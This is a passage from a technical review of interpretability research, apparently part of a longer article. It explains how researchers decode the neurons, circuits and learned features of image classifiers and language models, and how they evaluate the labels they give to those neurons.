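1. Select a pathway for the photograph.
2. Take the pathway's top neuron in the last convolutional layer, whether or not a neuron in another layer ranks higher.
3. Restore the entire network and search for an image that raises this neuron's activation as much as possible.

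The search works as before, but it now targets the neuron instead of the "fig" score. The pathway determines which neuron to decode, but neither the pathway nor the photograph affects the search itself, so the resulting image shows what the neuron responds to in general.

### The bird's eye

The photograph contains a bird as well as figs. The decoded pattern depended on how Khakzar and colleagues had selected the pathway.

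| Selection method | Pattern of the top neuron |
|---|---|
| NeuronIntGrad or NeuronMCT | A bird's eye |
| Distillation-guided routing, gates started at 1 | Feathers |
| Distillation-guided routing, gates started at random | Unrelated to the photograph |
| Greedy pruning | Unrelated to the photograph |

Khakzar and colleagues see the unrelated patterns as further confirmation that these pruned pathways do not encode the input. Dead neurons could explain the patterns. In the four-neuron network with input (2, 1), $b_2$ is the top second-layer neuron of the pruned pathway $\{a_2, b_2\}$. Decoding $b_2$ with the full network gives "$x_2$ exceeds $x_1$", which is false for this input. The paper doesn't report whether the top neurons of the pruned pathways had been dead. If they had, their images add little evidence beyond the earlier count of dead neurons.

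The most influential neuron decoded to a bird's eye, which is odd because its pathway decoded to figs without the bird. Birds may often appear beside figs in the training photographs, which would make an eye evidence for "fig". Alternatively, the neuron may also respond to other dark, round things, and the fruit activated it here. NeuronMCT ignores sign, so it could have picked a neuron that counted against "fig", but NeuronIntGrad keeps the sign and also led to an eye.

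The visualisation can't distinguish between these explanations. An attribution map for the neuron would help, since it would mark either the bird or the figs, but Khakzar and colleagues don't show one. They judged whether the pattern was relevant to the photograph, and because the photograph contains both a bird and fruit, a neuron that responds to either one would count as relevant. It's also unclear whether they consider the feathers relevant, because they say so in the text but describe the top neurons of the pruned pathways as unrelated to the input in the figure's caption.

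The paper and its appendix include only one example of a decoded top neuron. The experiment shows that the selection method can change which pattern one finds, but a single example can't show how often contribution scores lead to a relevant neuron.

### Neurons with several patterns

Polysemantic neurons make the problem worse. Suppose two neurons feed a third, with $h_1$ active for dogs and $h_2$ for cars:

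$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(3h_1 + h_2).$$

A photograph of a dog with $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0$ gives $p$ an activation of 6. A photograph of a car with $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 2$ gives it an activation of 2. If $p$ is the most influential neuron for the car photograph, the standard methods will misidentify what activated it there. A synthesised image will show mainly dog features, because they raise $p$ three times as fast as car features, and the strongest dataset examples will be dogs. Both methods correctly show what activates $p$ most, but car features activated it in this photograph.

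Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, estimated how common polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one pattern, are in ResNet-50's penultimate layer. For each neuron, they collected the 100 photographs that activated it most and cropped each one to the part that mattered for the activation. They then compared the crops using CLIP, a separate model that represents images as lists of numbers, with similar images close together. For a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons, splitting the crops into two groups made each group much more uniform, which suggests at least two patterns. Three of five randomly chosen neurons appeared polysemantic, which is a higher share, but five neurons are too few to estimate a rate.

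A person may also see two patterns where the network detects only one. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron that responded to toy windmills and dogs' ears, apparently because both contain triangles. CLIP, however, put the windmills and the dogs in separate groups. Looking at images alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a neuron is polysemantic, and one has to examine how the network computes the neuron's activation.

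### Reducing the network to one neuron's circuit

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, directly tested whether a neuron that responds to cats and cars detects some hidden feature they share or combines two unrelated features. If they share a feature, the same connections should produce both responses. If the features are unrelated, it should be possible to remove the connections for one response and keep the other.

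Their method prunes the network for the sake of a single neuron, in this case a whole channel. The units that it removes are kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another. Let $\theta$ be the network's original kernels, $\bar\theta$ the same list with some of them set to zero, and $f$ the neuron's activation. For images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the objective is

$$\min_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i)\bigr| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\bar\theta\|_0 \le \kappa.$$

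At most $\kappa$ kernels remain, and they keep their original weights. Retraining is not allowed, because it could create a computation that the original network didn't perform.

Trying every combination is impossible, so Hamblin and colleagues score each kernel and keep the highest. A kernel's output is a grid of numbers $a_{h,w}$ with height $H$ and width $W$, and its score for an image $x$ is

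$$S = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h,w} \left| a_{h,w}\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a_{h,w}} \right|.$$

When there are several images, the method sums their scores. The scoring follows NeuronMCT's activation-times-gradient rule, applied to connections instead of neurons and to a hidden neuron's activation instead of a class score. Taking the absolute value keeps strongly inhibitory kernels in the circuit too.

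The scoring avoids much of the earlier problem with dead neurons, even though the objective is a form of pruning. For a single image, a kernel that reads from a dead channel outputs zero, and a kernel that leads only into a dead channel has a gradient of zero, so both score zero. Removing other kernels can still reactivate a dead channel, but only if the circuit keeps enough connections through it.

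Hamblin and colleagues tested the scores on 60 channels in each of several networks, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Activation times gradient and two similar scores preserved the neurons' activations better than ranking kernels by the size of their weights. They also retrained AlexNet with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 56.6% to 53.0%. They extracted circuits for all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers of this version. With half the relevant kernels kept, every circuit's activations correlated above 0.99 with the original neuron's. With fewer, the results varied widely. At 0.1%, some neurons' activations were still well preserved, but 81% of the circuits no longer connected the input to the neuron.

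### From 12,864 kernels to 13

The clearest example is channel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. The published circuit contains 13 of the 12,864 kernels that lead to this neuron in the full network, few enough to draw in one diagram. Over the 2,000 photographs, the circuit's activations correlate highly with the full network's.

Hamblin and colleagues visualised the neuron twice, once using the full network and once using only the circuit. The full-network image suggests a complex pattern, but within the circuit the neuron appears mainly to detect a magenta dot right of centre. Khakzar and colleagues also used the full network for their visualisation, so the bird's eye might likewise be a more complicated picture than the neuron's ordinary behaviour justifies.

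The complicated picture may still be right. The circuit only has to reproduce the neuron's behaviour on photographs, but a search for the strongest possible activation can produce images unlike any photograph, and the other 12,851 kernels may matter a great deal for those. The correlation over random photographs can also be high even if the circuit misses a pattern that appears in only a few of them. Channel 56 is probably an unusually simple neuron, since most circuits of this relative size had failed in the retrained AlexNet.

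### Terriers and metal cylinders

To find polysemantic neurons, Hamblin and colleagues took the 300 image patches that most activated each channel, no two from the same activation map, and recorded the whole layer's response to each patch. If these responses formed distinct clusters, the channel was a candidate, because it responded strongly to groups of patches that produced different responses in the rest of the layer.

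One candidate was channel 9 in the fifth convolutional layer of the retrained AlexNet. Its patches showed terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues extracted one circuit using only the terrier patches and another using only the cylinder patches, at 70 sizes from 50% down to 0.5% of the relevant kernels. They then measured how far each circuit's activations deviated from the original activations on both kinds of patch.

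As the circuits shrank, each stopped responding to the other's category well before it stopped responding to its own. The circuits used largely the same kernels in the first layer, which detects simple things such as edges, but their kernels differed more in later layers. Visualising the neuron inside each circuit gave clearly different images. These results support the view that the neuron combines separate features.

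Any two small circuits might have differed in this way, so Hamblin and colleagues ran a control. They mixed the terrier and cylinder images, split them at random into two halves and extracted a circuit for each half. Each circuit preserved the other half's activations about as well as its own half's, and the two circuits shared most of their kernels. The separation in the main test therefore came from the categories. A second neuron, which responds to monkeys' faces and written text, also split into two circuits.

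But separate circuits don't always mean unrelated patterns. Hamblin and colleagues applied the method to a neuron that detects concentric circles, using drawings of quarter-circle arcs. A circuit extracted for one arc still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but no longer responded to arcs at other angles. The circuits for two different angles shared less than a tenth of their kernels. Handling the left and right sides of a circle separately doesn't make a circle detector polysemantic. The terrier result is convincing because the circuits, the patches and the visualisations all point to two different things.

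The same neuron had negative activations for right-angled corners, and different circuits produced this inhibition for corners at different angles. The neuron therefore represents circles as opposed to squares. An image that maximises its activation shows the circles but not the corners that inhibit it.

With this method, the 2021 procedure could be adapted to decode one photograph by scoring the kernels on that photograph alone, keeping the highest-scoring ones and visualising the top neuron inside the resulting circuit. In the dog-and-car example, the connection from $h_1$ scores 0 on the car photograph and the connection from $h_2$ scores 2, so keeping only the second makes the visualisation show a car. Hamblin and colleagues extracted circuits for single drawings of arcs, but the published photographic examples use groups of patches. A circuit for one photograph may be less reliable,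 because scoring on one image does not average out that image's peculiarities.

### Sorting a neuron's examples by what feeds them

Dreyer and colleagues also assume that each pattern has its own circuit, but they look only one layer down and remove nothing. For neuron $k$ in layer $L$, they credit each neuron $i$ in the layer below with

$$R_i = A_i^{L-1}\, \frac{\partial A_k^L}{\partial A_i^{L-1}},$$

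where $A$ stands for activation. This gives one list of numbers per photograph, recording which lower neurons activated $k$. They compute the list for the neuron's 100 strongest photographs and sort the lists into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron" with a single meaning.

In the dog-and-car example, the dog photograph has the list (6, 0) and the car photograph (0, 2). Photographs of other dogs and cars should have lists close to these. To find which of a neuron's patterns was responsible for its activation on a new photograph, one computes the photograph's list and finds the group with the nearest average.

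The groups often make sense to a person. For one neuron in ResNet-50, they were printed letters and orcas. For another, they were badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. To test PURE more systematically, Dreyer and colleagues compared it with an approach that O'Mahony and others proposed in 2023, which groups photographs by the activations of the neuron's whole layer. They measured CLIP distances, which should be small within a group and large between groups. PURE separated the patterns better in ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, with two, three, four or five groups. It did almost as well as grouping the cropped images with DINOv2, a large vision model that they treated as an ideal.

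A layer's activations depend on everything in a photograph. One neuron in ResNet-101 responds to vegetation on the horizon. Photographs with boats and photographs with aeroplanes produced different layer activations, although neither object mattered to the neuron. The lists in PURE contain only what contributed to the neuron's activation, so such objects have little effect on them.

Scoring with CLIP favours visual similarity, as the windmills and dogs' ears showed. In that case, a method that kept the photographs together would score worse even though it was right about the network. Dreyer and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest tests with people or in controlled settings. The number of groups also has to be set in advance. Two groups were too few for a neuron with three patterns, and k-means will still split the examples for a neuron that has only one pattern.

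The restriction to 100 photographs is a more serious problem for decoding. If more than 100 dog photographs activate $p$ more strongly than any car photograph does, no car enters the analysis. The method would then form two groups of dogs and assign the car photograph to one of them. Rejecting photographs that are too far from both groups would catch some of these errors. The published tests evaluate the groups formed from the strongest photographs, so they don't show how often the method assigns a new photograph correctly.

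### Choosing examples by use instead of strength

A neuron can respond strongly to an image without affecting the answer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, therefore choose dataset examples by how much the network used the neuron. Their method, relevance maximisation, starts from a class score and passes relevance backwards, as in layer-wise relevance propagation. It then ranks images by the relevance that reaches the channel:

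$$T_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta) \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_{\max}(x) = \max_i R_i(x \mid \theta).$$

Here $i$ runs over the channel's positions, and $\theta$ now stands for the chosen conditions, such as the class to explain, so the same neuron can have different examples for different classes.

The four-neuron network shows why the ranking can change. At the input (4, 3), $a_2$ has an activation of 3 but gets no relevance, because $2 \cdot 3 - 2 \cdot 4$ is negative and $b_2$ therefore outputs 0. At (0, 1), $a_2$ has an activation of only 1 but supplies the whole response of 2. So (4, 3) ranks above (0, 1) by activation but below it by relevance. Achtibat and colleagues use a similar case, with one positive and one negative weight, to explain their method.

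They also found that, in a middle layer of a ResNet, average activation and average relevance had a correlation of just 0.111 across the positions in one channel. For a single strongly active neuron, the correlation between activation and relevance was 0.547. These results show that how strongly a neuron activates is an unreliable measure of how much the network uses it, though two measurements in one layer don't establish typical values.

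### One channel, several uses

In one example, a version of VGG-16 recognised a safe in a photograph partly by a watermark across the picture. Achtibat and colleagues looked up the channels most relevant in the watermarked area. The images that activated these channels most strongly suggested that they detect white strokes. The images in which the channels were most relevant pointed more specifically to white strokes in written characters.

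Achtibat and colleagues then examined one of these channels, number 361, in other classes. For "whistle", "mop", "screw" and several more, the network also used it to detect watermarks. For "puma" it detected the whiskers, and for "spider's web" the web itself. All of these contain thin pale lines, so the channel may respond to one pattern that is useful for several classes, rather than to several unrelated patterns. Knowing the class still matters, because "whiskers" would misdescribe the channel's role in the photograph of the safe.

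Channels can also have similar activations but opposite effects. Achtibat and colleagues compared four channels that all respond to buttons or keys. On a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons supported the correct class, a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it, and the fourth was active but had no relevance. On a laptop, the signs of the first three were nearly reversed. Labeling each channel "buttons" would be correct but would hide how the network distinguishes the two objects.

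The method can also show which lower channels contributed to a channel's response in a particular photograph. For a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, VGG-16 used a channel that Achtibat and colleagues describe as "animal on branch". Much of its relevance came from lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers, so both the branch and the bird contributed to the response. As in PURE, the explanation comes from the neuron's inputs, but it applies to one photograph and one class instead of a group of examples.

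Relevance-based examples have their own bias. The backward pass starts with the class score, so total relevance is higher for an image with a high "dog" score than for one with a low score. The top examples for "dog" therefore tend to be obvious dogs, whatever the neuron responds to. Comparing several neurons for the same class, as in the button example, reduces this bias because it holds the class constant.

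Ranking photographs by the neuron's relevance to "fig" and marking the part of each that activated it could also help to explain the bird's eye. If the marks fell on birds among the fruit, the eye would be real evidence for figs. If they fell on the fruit, the neuron's visualisation would have been misleading about its role.

### Directions instead of neurons

All these methods start with a neuron and then work out which of its patterns applies. An alternative is to find better units to begin with. Add a second neuron to the dog-and-car example, with the same inputs but different weights:

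$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(3h_1 + h_2), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + 3h_2).$$

Both neurons respond to dogs and cars, but since $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never negative, the pair of activations is

$$(p, q) = h_1 \cdot (3, 1) + h_2 \cdot (1, 3).$$

The combination $(3p - q)/8$ equals $h_1$, so it responds only to dogs, and $(3q - p)/8$ equals $h_2$, so it responds only to cars. The weights in such a combination form a direction. Hamblin and colleagues define a feature as the dot product of a layer's activations with a direction. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight is on that neuron.

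Directions can also receive credit for the response. Suppose the response is just $p$. On the car photograph, where $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 2$, the neuron $p$ contributes 2, but its meaning is ambiguous. Splitting the activations by direction credits the car pattern with $2 \cdot 1 = 2$ and the dog pattern with $0 \cdot 3 = 0$. One would then decode the most influential direction instead of the neuron.

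In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance, and there may be more patterns than neurons. With three patterns in two neurons, no set of weighted sums can isolate all three. Hamblin and colleagues mention a proposal that networks combine unrelated features to fit more of them into the available neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the patterns anyway, assuming that only a few are present in any one image.

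In the CODEC experiments by Melander and colleagues, the autoencoder trained on activations learned directions in the sense used here, and it isolated classes less well than the one trained on contributions. PURE similarly outperformed grouping by activations. Both results suggest that looking for patterns in what a network uses works better than looking for them in everything that is active. But Melander and colleagues switched off whole channels, so their test doesn't show the effect of removing a single direction and leaving the rest of each channel intact.

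The directions depend on the training data, the number of components and the penalty that keeps them sparse, unlike the neurons they replace, which are part of the network. They also describe the layer incompletely, and what they miss may matter for a particular photograph. Which direction is most influential therefore depends on the chosen set of directions as well as the rule for assigning credit.

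## Decoding pathways and neurons in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that could come next. Both decoding questions still apply. The response is usually the score of the predicted token, and a pathway, which researchers call a circuit, is a set of neurons that produces that score. But gradient ascent, the main way to synthesise an input for an image network, works badly on text.

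The model first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and gradient ascent adjusts those numbers. Suppose a tiny vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(e_1 + e_2)$. Gradient ascent restricted to embeddings of length 2 ends at about (1.41, 1.41), where the activation is 2.83. Neither token has that embedding, and each gives an activation of only 2. Unlike a slightly altered image, which is still an image, a point between two token embeddings doesn't correspond to any text. Trying every possible text is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ ten-token sequences.

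Researchers therefore mostly use dataset examples, which here are the passages in a large body of text that activate a neuron most. Nobody can read the examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a second language model summarises them. OpenAI introduced the standard version of this method in 2023. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it, GPT-4 receives five excerpts of 64 tokens each and writes a short description that serves as the neuron's label. Because the excerpts are the ones that activate the neuron most, the label can miss patterns that activate a polysemantic neuron more weakly.

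### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it might have memorised the answer.

The nodes in Lindsey and colleagues' circuit are learned features instead of neurons. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls the result a replacement model. For each prompt, "error nodes" account for the differences between the replacement and the original, and the attention patterns are kept from the original. An attribution graph then shows which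 features contributed to the answer and how they affected one another. The researchers removed the weak nodes, labelled the others by reading text examples and grouped similar ones by hand.

The graph contained a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a more direct shortcut. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the route in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because disrupting the computation alone would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

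Success on this prompt is weak evidence of success on the average prompt. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they can't interpret the error nodes.

### The same question, neuron by neuron

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, using the model's own neurons. They also published a list of the neurons they interpreted, so readers can follow the decoding from start to finish.

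A neuron here is one unit in a feed-forward layer. The same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes. A neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive because these layers multiply two signals together. Each neuron therefore has one label for each sign. "L23/N8079−" means the negative activations of neuron 8079 in layer 23.

The procedure for the Dallas question had five steps:

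1. Define the response as the sum of the five highest next-token logits.
2. Credit every neuron with a rule called RelP, which multiplies its activation by a gradient. The backward pass treats the nonlinear parts of the network as constants and halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply.
3. Keep the neurons credited with at least 0.5% of the response, except for 12 that Arora and colleagues excluded by hand. This left 257.
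4. Look up the neurons' automatic labels, select 23 with especially meaningful labels, and sort them into groups.
5. Steer each group by multiplying its original activations by a number between −4 and 4, and record the model's new top answers.

The halving in step 2 prevents double counting. If signals of 3 and 2 multiply to 6, activation times gradient credits each signal with 6, for a total of 12. Halving credits each signal with 3, which brings the total back to 6.

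| Group | Neurons | What their labels describe |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals, including one neuron for Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | States and statehood, in English or several languages |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that involve the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Includes one neuron for words ending in "un" |

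The group names include interpretation that makes them more specific than the automatic labels. Neither neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas, and a neuron for words ending in "un" probably helps to produce many words besides "Austin". The names describe the neurons' presumed roles in this answer, which is what a decoded pathway should capture.

Steering supported most of the interpretation. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Steering any group except "state" changed the top answer. The six "state" neurons had received substantial credit and had sensible labels, so without the steering test they would have looked as important to the answer as the others.

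The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found, even though the model and the type of node were different. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Arora and colleagues knew the earlier groups when they selected 23 neurons by hand. The account does not cover the other 234 neurons, which make up 91% of the circuit. The threshold in step 3 also keeps only neurons with positive credit, so the circuit leaves out those that count against the answer.

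Arora and colleagues then examined the neuron with the most credit in the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079−, which is labeled "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". They varied its activation from zero to twice the original value on 50 questions of the same kind, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. For most questions, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, which for Dallas means answering "Texas" instead of "Austin".

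The label describes when the neuron is active. The steering test shows that the neuron helps the model move from the state to its capital, an effect one could not have inferred from the label alone. The "fig" experiment on images produced only the equivalent of the label, so it did not establish how the bird's-eye neuron affected the answer.

### Neurons compared with learned features

Researchers had turned to learned features partly because they believed circuits of neurons would be far too large. Arora and colleagues tested this belief on subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured the response as the difference between the two words' logits.

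For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the nodes on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top $k$ on 40 new pairs. Let $m(C)$ be the average response with only the circuit $C$ intact and all other nodes at their average activations, $m(\varnothing)$ the response with every node at its average, and $m(M)$ the response of the full model. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

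A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model with the circuit removed. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, since it reproduces the response and none of the response remains without it.

Earlier comparisons used the outputs of the feed-forward layers as "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside those layers, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each inner activation separately, which favors distinct roles for individual neurons, whereas each output mixes many neurons. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Neurons were also competitive with features in tests on two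 Gemma 2 models.

Two hundred neurons may still be hard to understand, because the connections between them matter too. When Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. Agreement is a simple task with only two possible answers, so the size of its circuit is a poor guide to the size of circuits for open-ended behaviour.

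*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) offers one explanation for the similar performance. Many features in transcoders, the type of network used to build attribution graphs, line up with single neurons and are active at the same times. For these features, decoding the feature or the matching neuron gives much the same result. The paper also finds that the most active neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features.

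### Circuits small enough to read whole

A different approach is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

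They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a fixed level, with all other nodes held at their average activations. When the models performed equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model.

One of the published circuits decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

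1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Here one can decode the pathway and every neuron in it, and see from the connections how the parts combine. This task uses only 9 of the 41 connections between the circuit's main components and the rest of the network, so the components may do other things in other texts. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes do not have a single meaning across the full training data.

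Searching for a small circuit is a form of the pruning objective, which can select neurons that the original network did not use. To guard against this, Gao and colleagues also removed each circuit from the intact model, and performance fell sharply. In the four-neuron network at (2, 1), the false pathway $\{a_2, b_2\}$ would fail this test because removing it leaves the response at 2. But the correct pathway $\{a_1, b_1\}$ would also fail, because removing $a_1$ activates $b_2$. Passing the test is therefore evidence that the model uses a circuit, but a correct circuit can also fail if other neurons compensate for its removal.

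Another circuit gives more direct evidence that the decoding is right, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict new mistakes. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for any other token, a flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, while a nested list with two in 40 tokens averages only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the complete, unpruned model and found that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

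They analysed three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even among these, the bracket circuit was much more entangled than the quotation-mark circuit, with 283 connections between its six main channels and the rest of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides broader support, reporting that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

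Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to replace the most capable models. They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are promising, but they don't show that the dense model's whole circuit has the same structure as the sparse model's.

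### How neurons change routes during training

A model's circuits can change during training even when its answers do not. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B, an open language model, and ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M. They used phrases such as "The key to the cabinet", which requires "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which requires "are". A circuit for this task has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the end of the phrase and choose the matching verb.

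Pythia-1B answered 99.0% of the test pairs correctly after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and 94.8% at the end. Yao and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Early in training, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all of it. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so.

To find out which head a neuron worked through, they used two interventions. For a neuron at the subject, the steps are:

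1. Change the neuron's activation and measure the effect on the choice of verb.
2. Make the same change, but hold the signal that one head carries from that position at its original value.
3. Assign the part of the effect that disappears to the route through that head.

For example, if the effect fell from 0.5 to 0.1, 80% of it would have passed through that head. They classified neurons at the end of the phrase by which head's signal each neuron responded to.

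Yao and colleagues applied this to the 32 top-ranked neurons at each checkpoint. Early on, most used the main head in layer 15. Later, neurons before layer 13 began to work through both heads, and by the end most neurons in the circuit used the head in layer 13. Largely the same neurons can therefore belong to different routes at different times. A label that records only what activates a neuron could stay correct throughout and miss this change.

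The circuit also generally shrank, though not steadily. Controlling at least half of the behaviour in Pythia-1B took about 42 subject neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These counts are estimates because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. Eighteen of the 21 neurons at step 18,000 were still in the set at the end of training.

The circuit found in the final model consists of 18 neurons and the head in layer 13. Ten of the neurons detect plurals at the subject. They activate about as much for singular subjects as for words that aren't nouns, so the circuit appears to represent a singular subject mainly by the absence of a plural signal. The head carries the signal to the end of the phrase, where some of the other eight neurons support the correct verb form and others oppose it.

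The original gap in log probability between the correct and incorrect verb was 3.48. Setting the circuit to its average activations reduced the gap by 78%, to 0.76. Replacing the activations with those from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number moved the gap to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the other sentence's value of −3.48. The effects were nearly as large on natural sentences from Wikipedia, at 73% and 82%.

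These are high figures for so few neurons, but the circuit covers only the route through one head. Yao and colleagues note that another head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They also made several choices by hand, including adding neurons they had found with another method.

### Scoring a word label

All of these studies need a way to tell good labels from bad ones. In the most common method, simulation scoring, a language model uses only the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For the Dallas circuit, researchers had generated 20 candidate labels per neuron and kept the one that gave the best predictions.

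A label can miss one of a neuron's input patterns and still get a high correlation score. For example, a text version of the previous section's neuron, which responds strongly to dogs and weakly to cars, could have activations of 6, 2, 0 and 0 on the words "dog", "car", "tree" and "house". A scorer given the label "dogs" might predict 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.94, even though the label doesn't explain why the neuron is active on "car".

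Most labels score far below that. OpenAI's 2023 study labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 reached a score of 0.8, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. A score can be low because the label is poor, the scorer is poor, or the neuron has no simple pattern. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automatic scores to choices in the testing pipeline.

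A scorer can even succeed without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored evaluations of 500 features in GPT-2 small, in which language models had judged marked passages. A simple rule that used the marks but not the label reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models, which had the labels, reached 0.838. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence of a good label, although the result doesn't prove that the language models relied on the marks.

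Evaluation passages are often cut so that the strongest activation falls in the middle, which can also let a simulator guess its position without using the label. When the researchers used ordinary text cut at random points, simulation with the correct label had a correlation of 0.331 over 49 features, compared with 0.013 for labels shuffled between features, so the labels did contain real information. But 44 of the 49 features scored higher on the stored passages than on ordinary text, though differences in length and content may explain part of the gap.

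A label can also describe its examples correctly but be too narrow. Arora and colleagues read the top examples for neurons in one of their agreement circuits and compared their own interpretations with the automatic labels.

| Neuron | From the automatic labels | Manual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| L19/N12056 | The token "podem" (positive); direct references to objects or concepts (negative) | Plural verb forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese (positive); plural subjects in English (negative) |
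| L17/N4140 | Words for qualities or categories (positive) | Plural nouns in several languages (positive) |
| L30/N11158 | "It" and "may" (positive) | The English pronoun "it" (positive); Russian singular nouns and pronouns (negative) |

"Podem" is Portuguese for "they can", so the first label correctly identifies one example but misses the grammatical pattern. The manual interpretations explain much better why these neurons matter for agreement. But Arora and colleagues knew the task when they read the examples, which could have led them to see grammar where another reader would not.

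*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes intervention scoring, which changes a feature's activation and measures how well its label predicts the effect on the model. This score can disagree with one based on predicting activations. A scorer could use the label of L23/N8079− to predict its activations perfectly and still fail to predict that changing the neuron makes the model answer "Texas". A stricter test replaces the real activations with those predicted from the labels and checks whether the model still works. The same paper reports that an attempt at this had mostly negative results, so the labels lose information that the model needs.

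*ADAG* (2026), a follow-up to Arora and colleagues' work on neuron circuits, therefore writes two descriptions for each group of neurons, one of the input that activates it and one of its contribution to the output. A language model then combines them into one summary. For a neuron like L23/N8079−, the second description could record its role in getting from Texas to Austin.

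## Whether decoded patterns stay the same

A decoded pattern is easier to trust if a second researcher, asking the same question about the same network, would find the same pattern. That researcher might start the image search from different noise, choose the pathway with other settings, use a slightly different photograph or draw a new sample of examples. They might also retrain the network. Two different patterns can both be correct, because one neuron can respond to several patterns.

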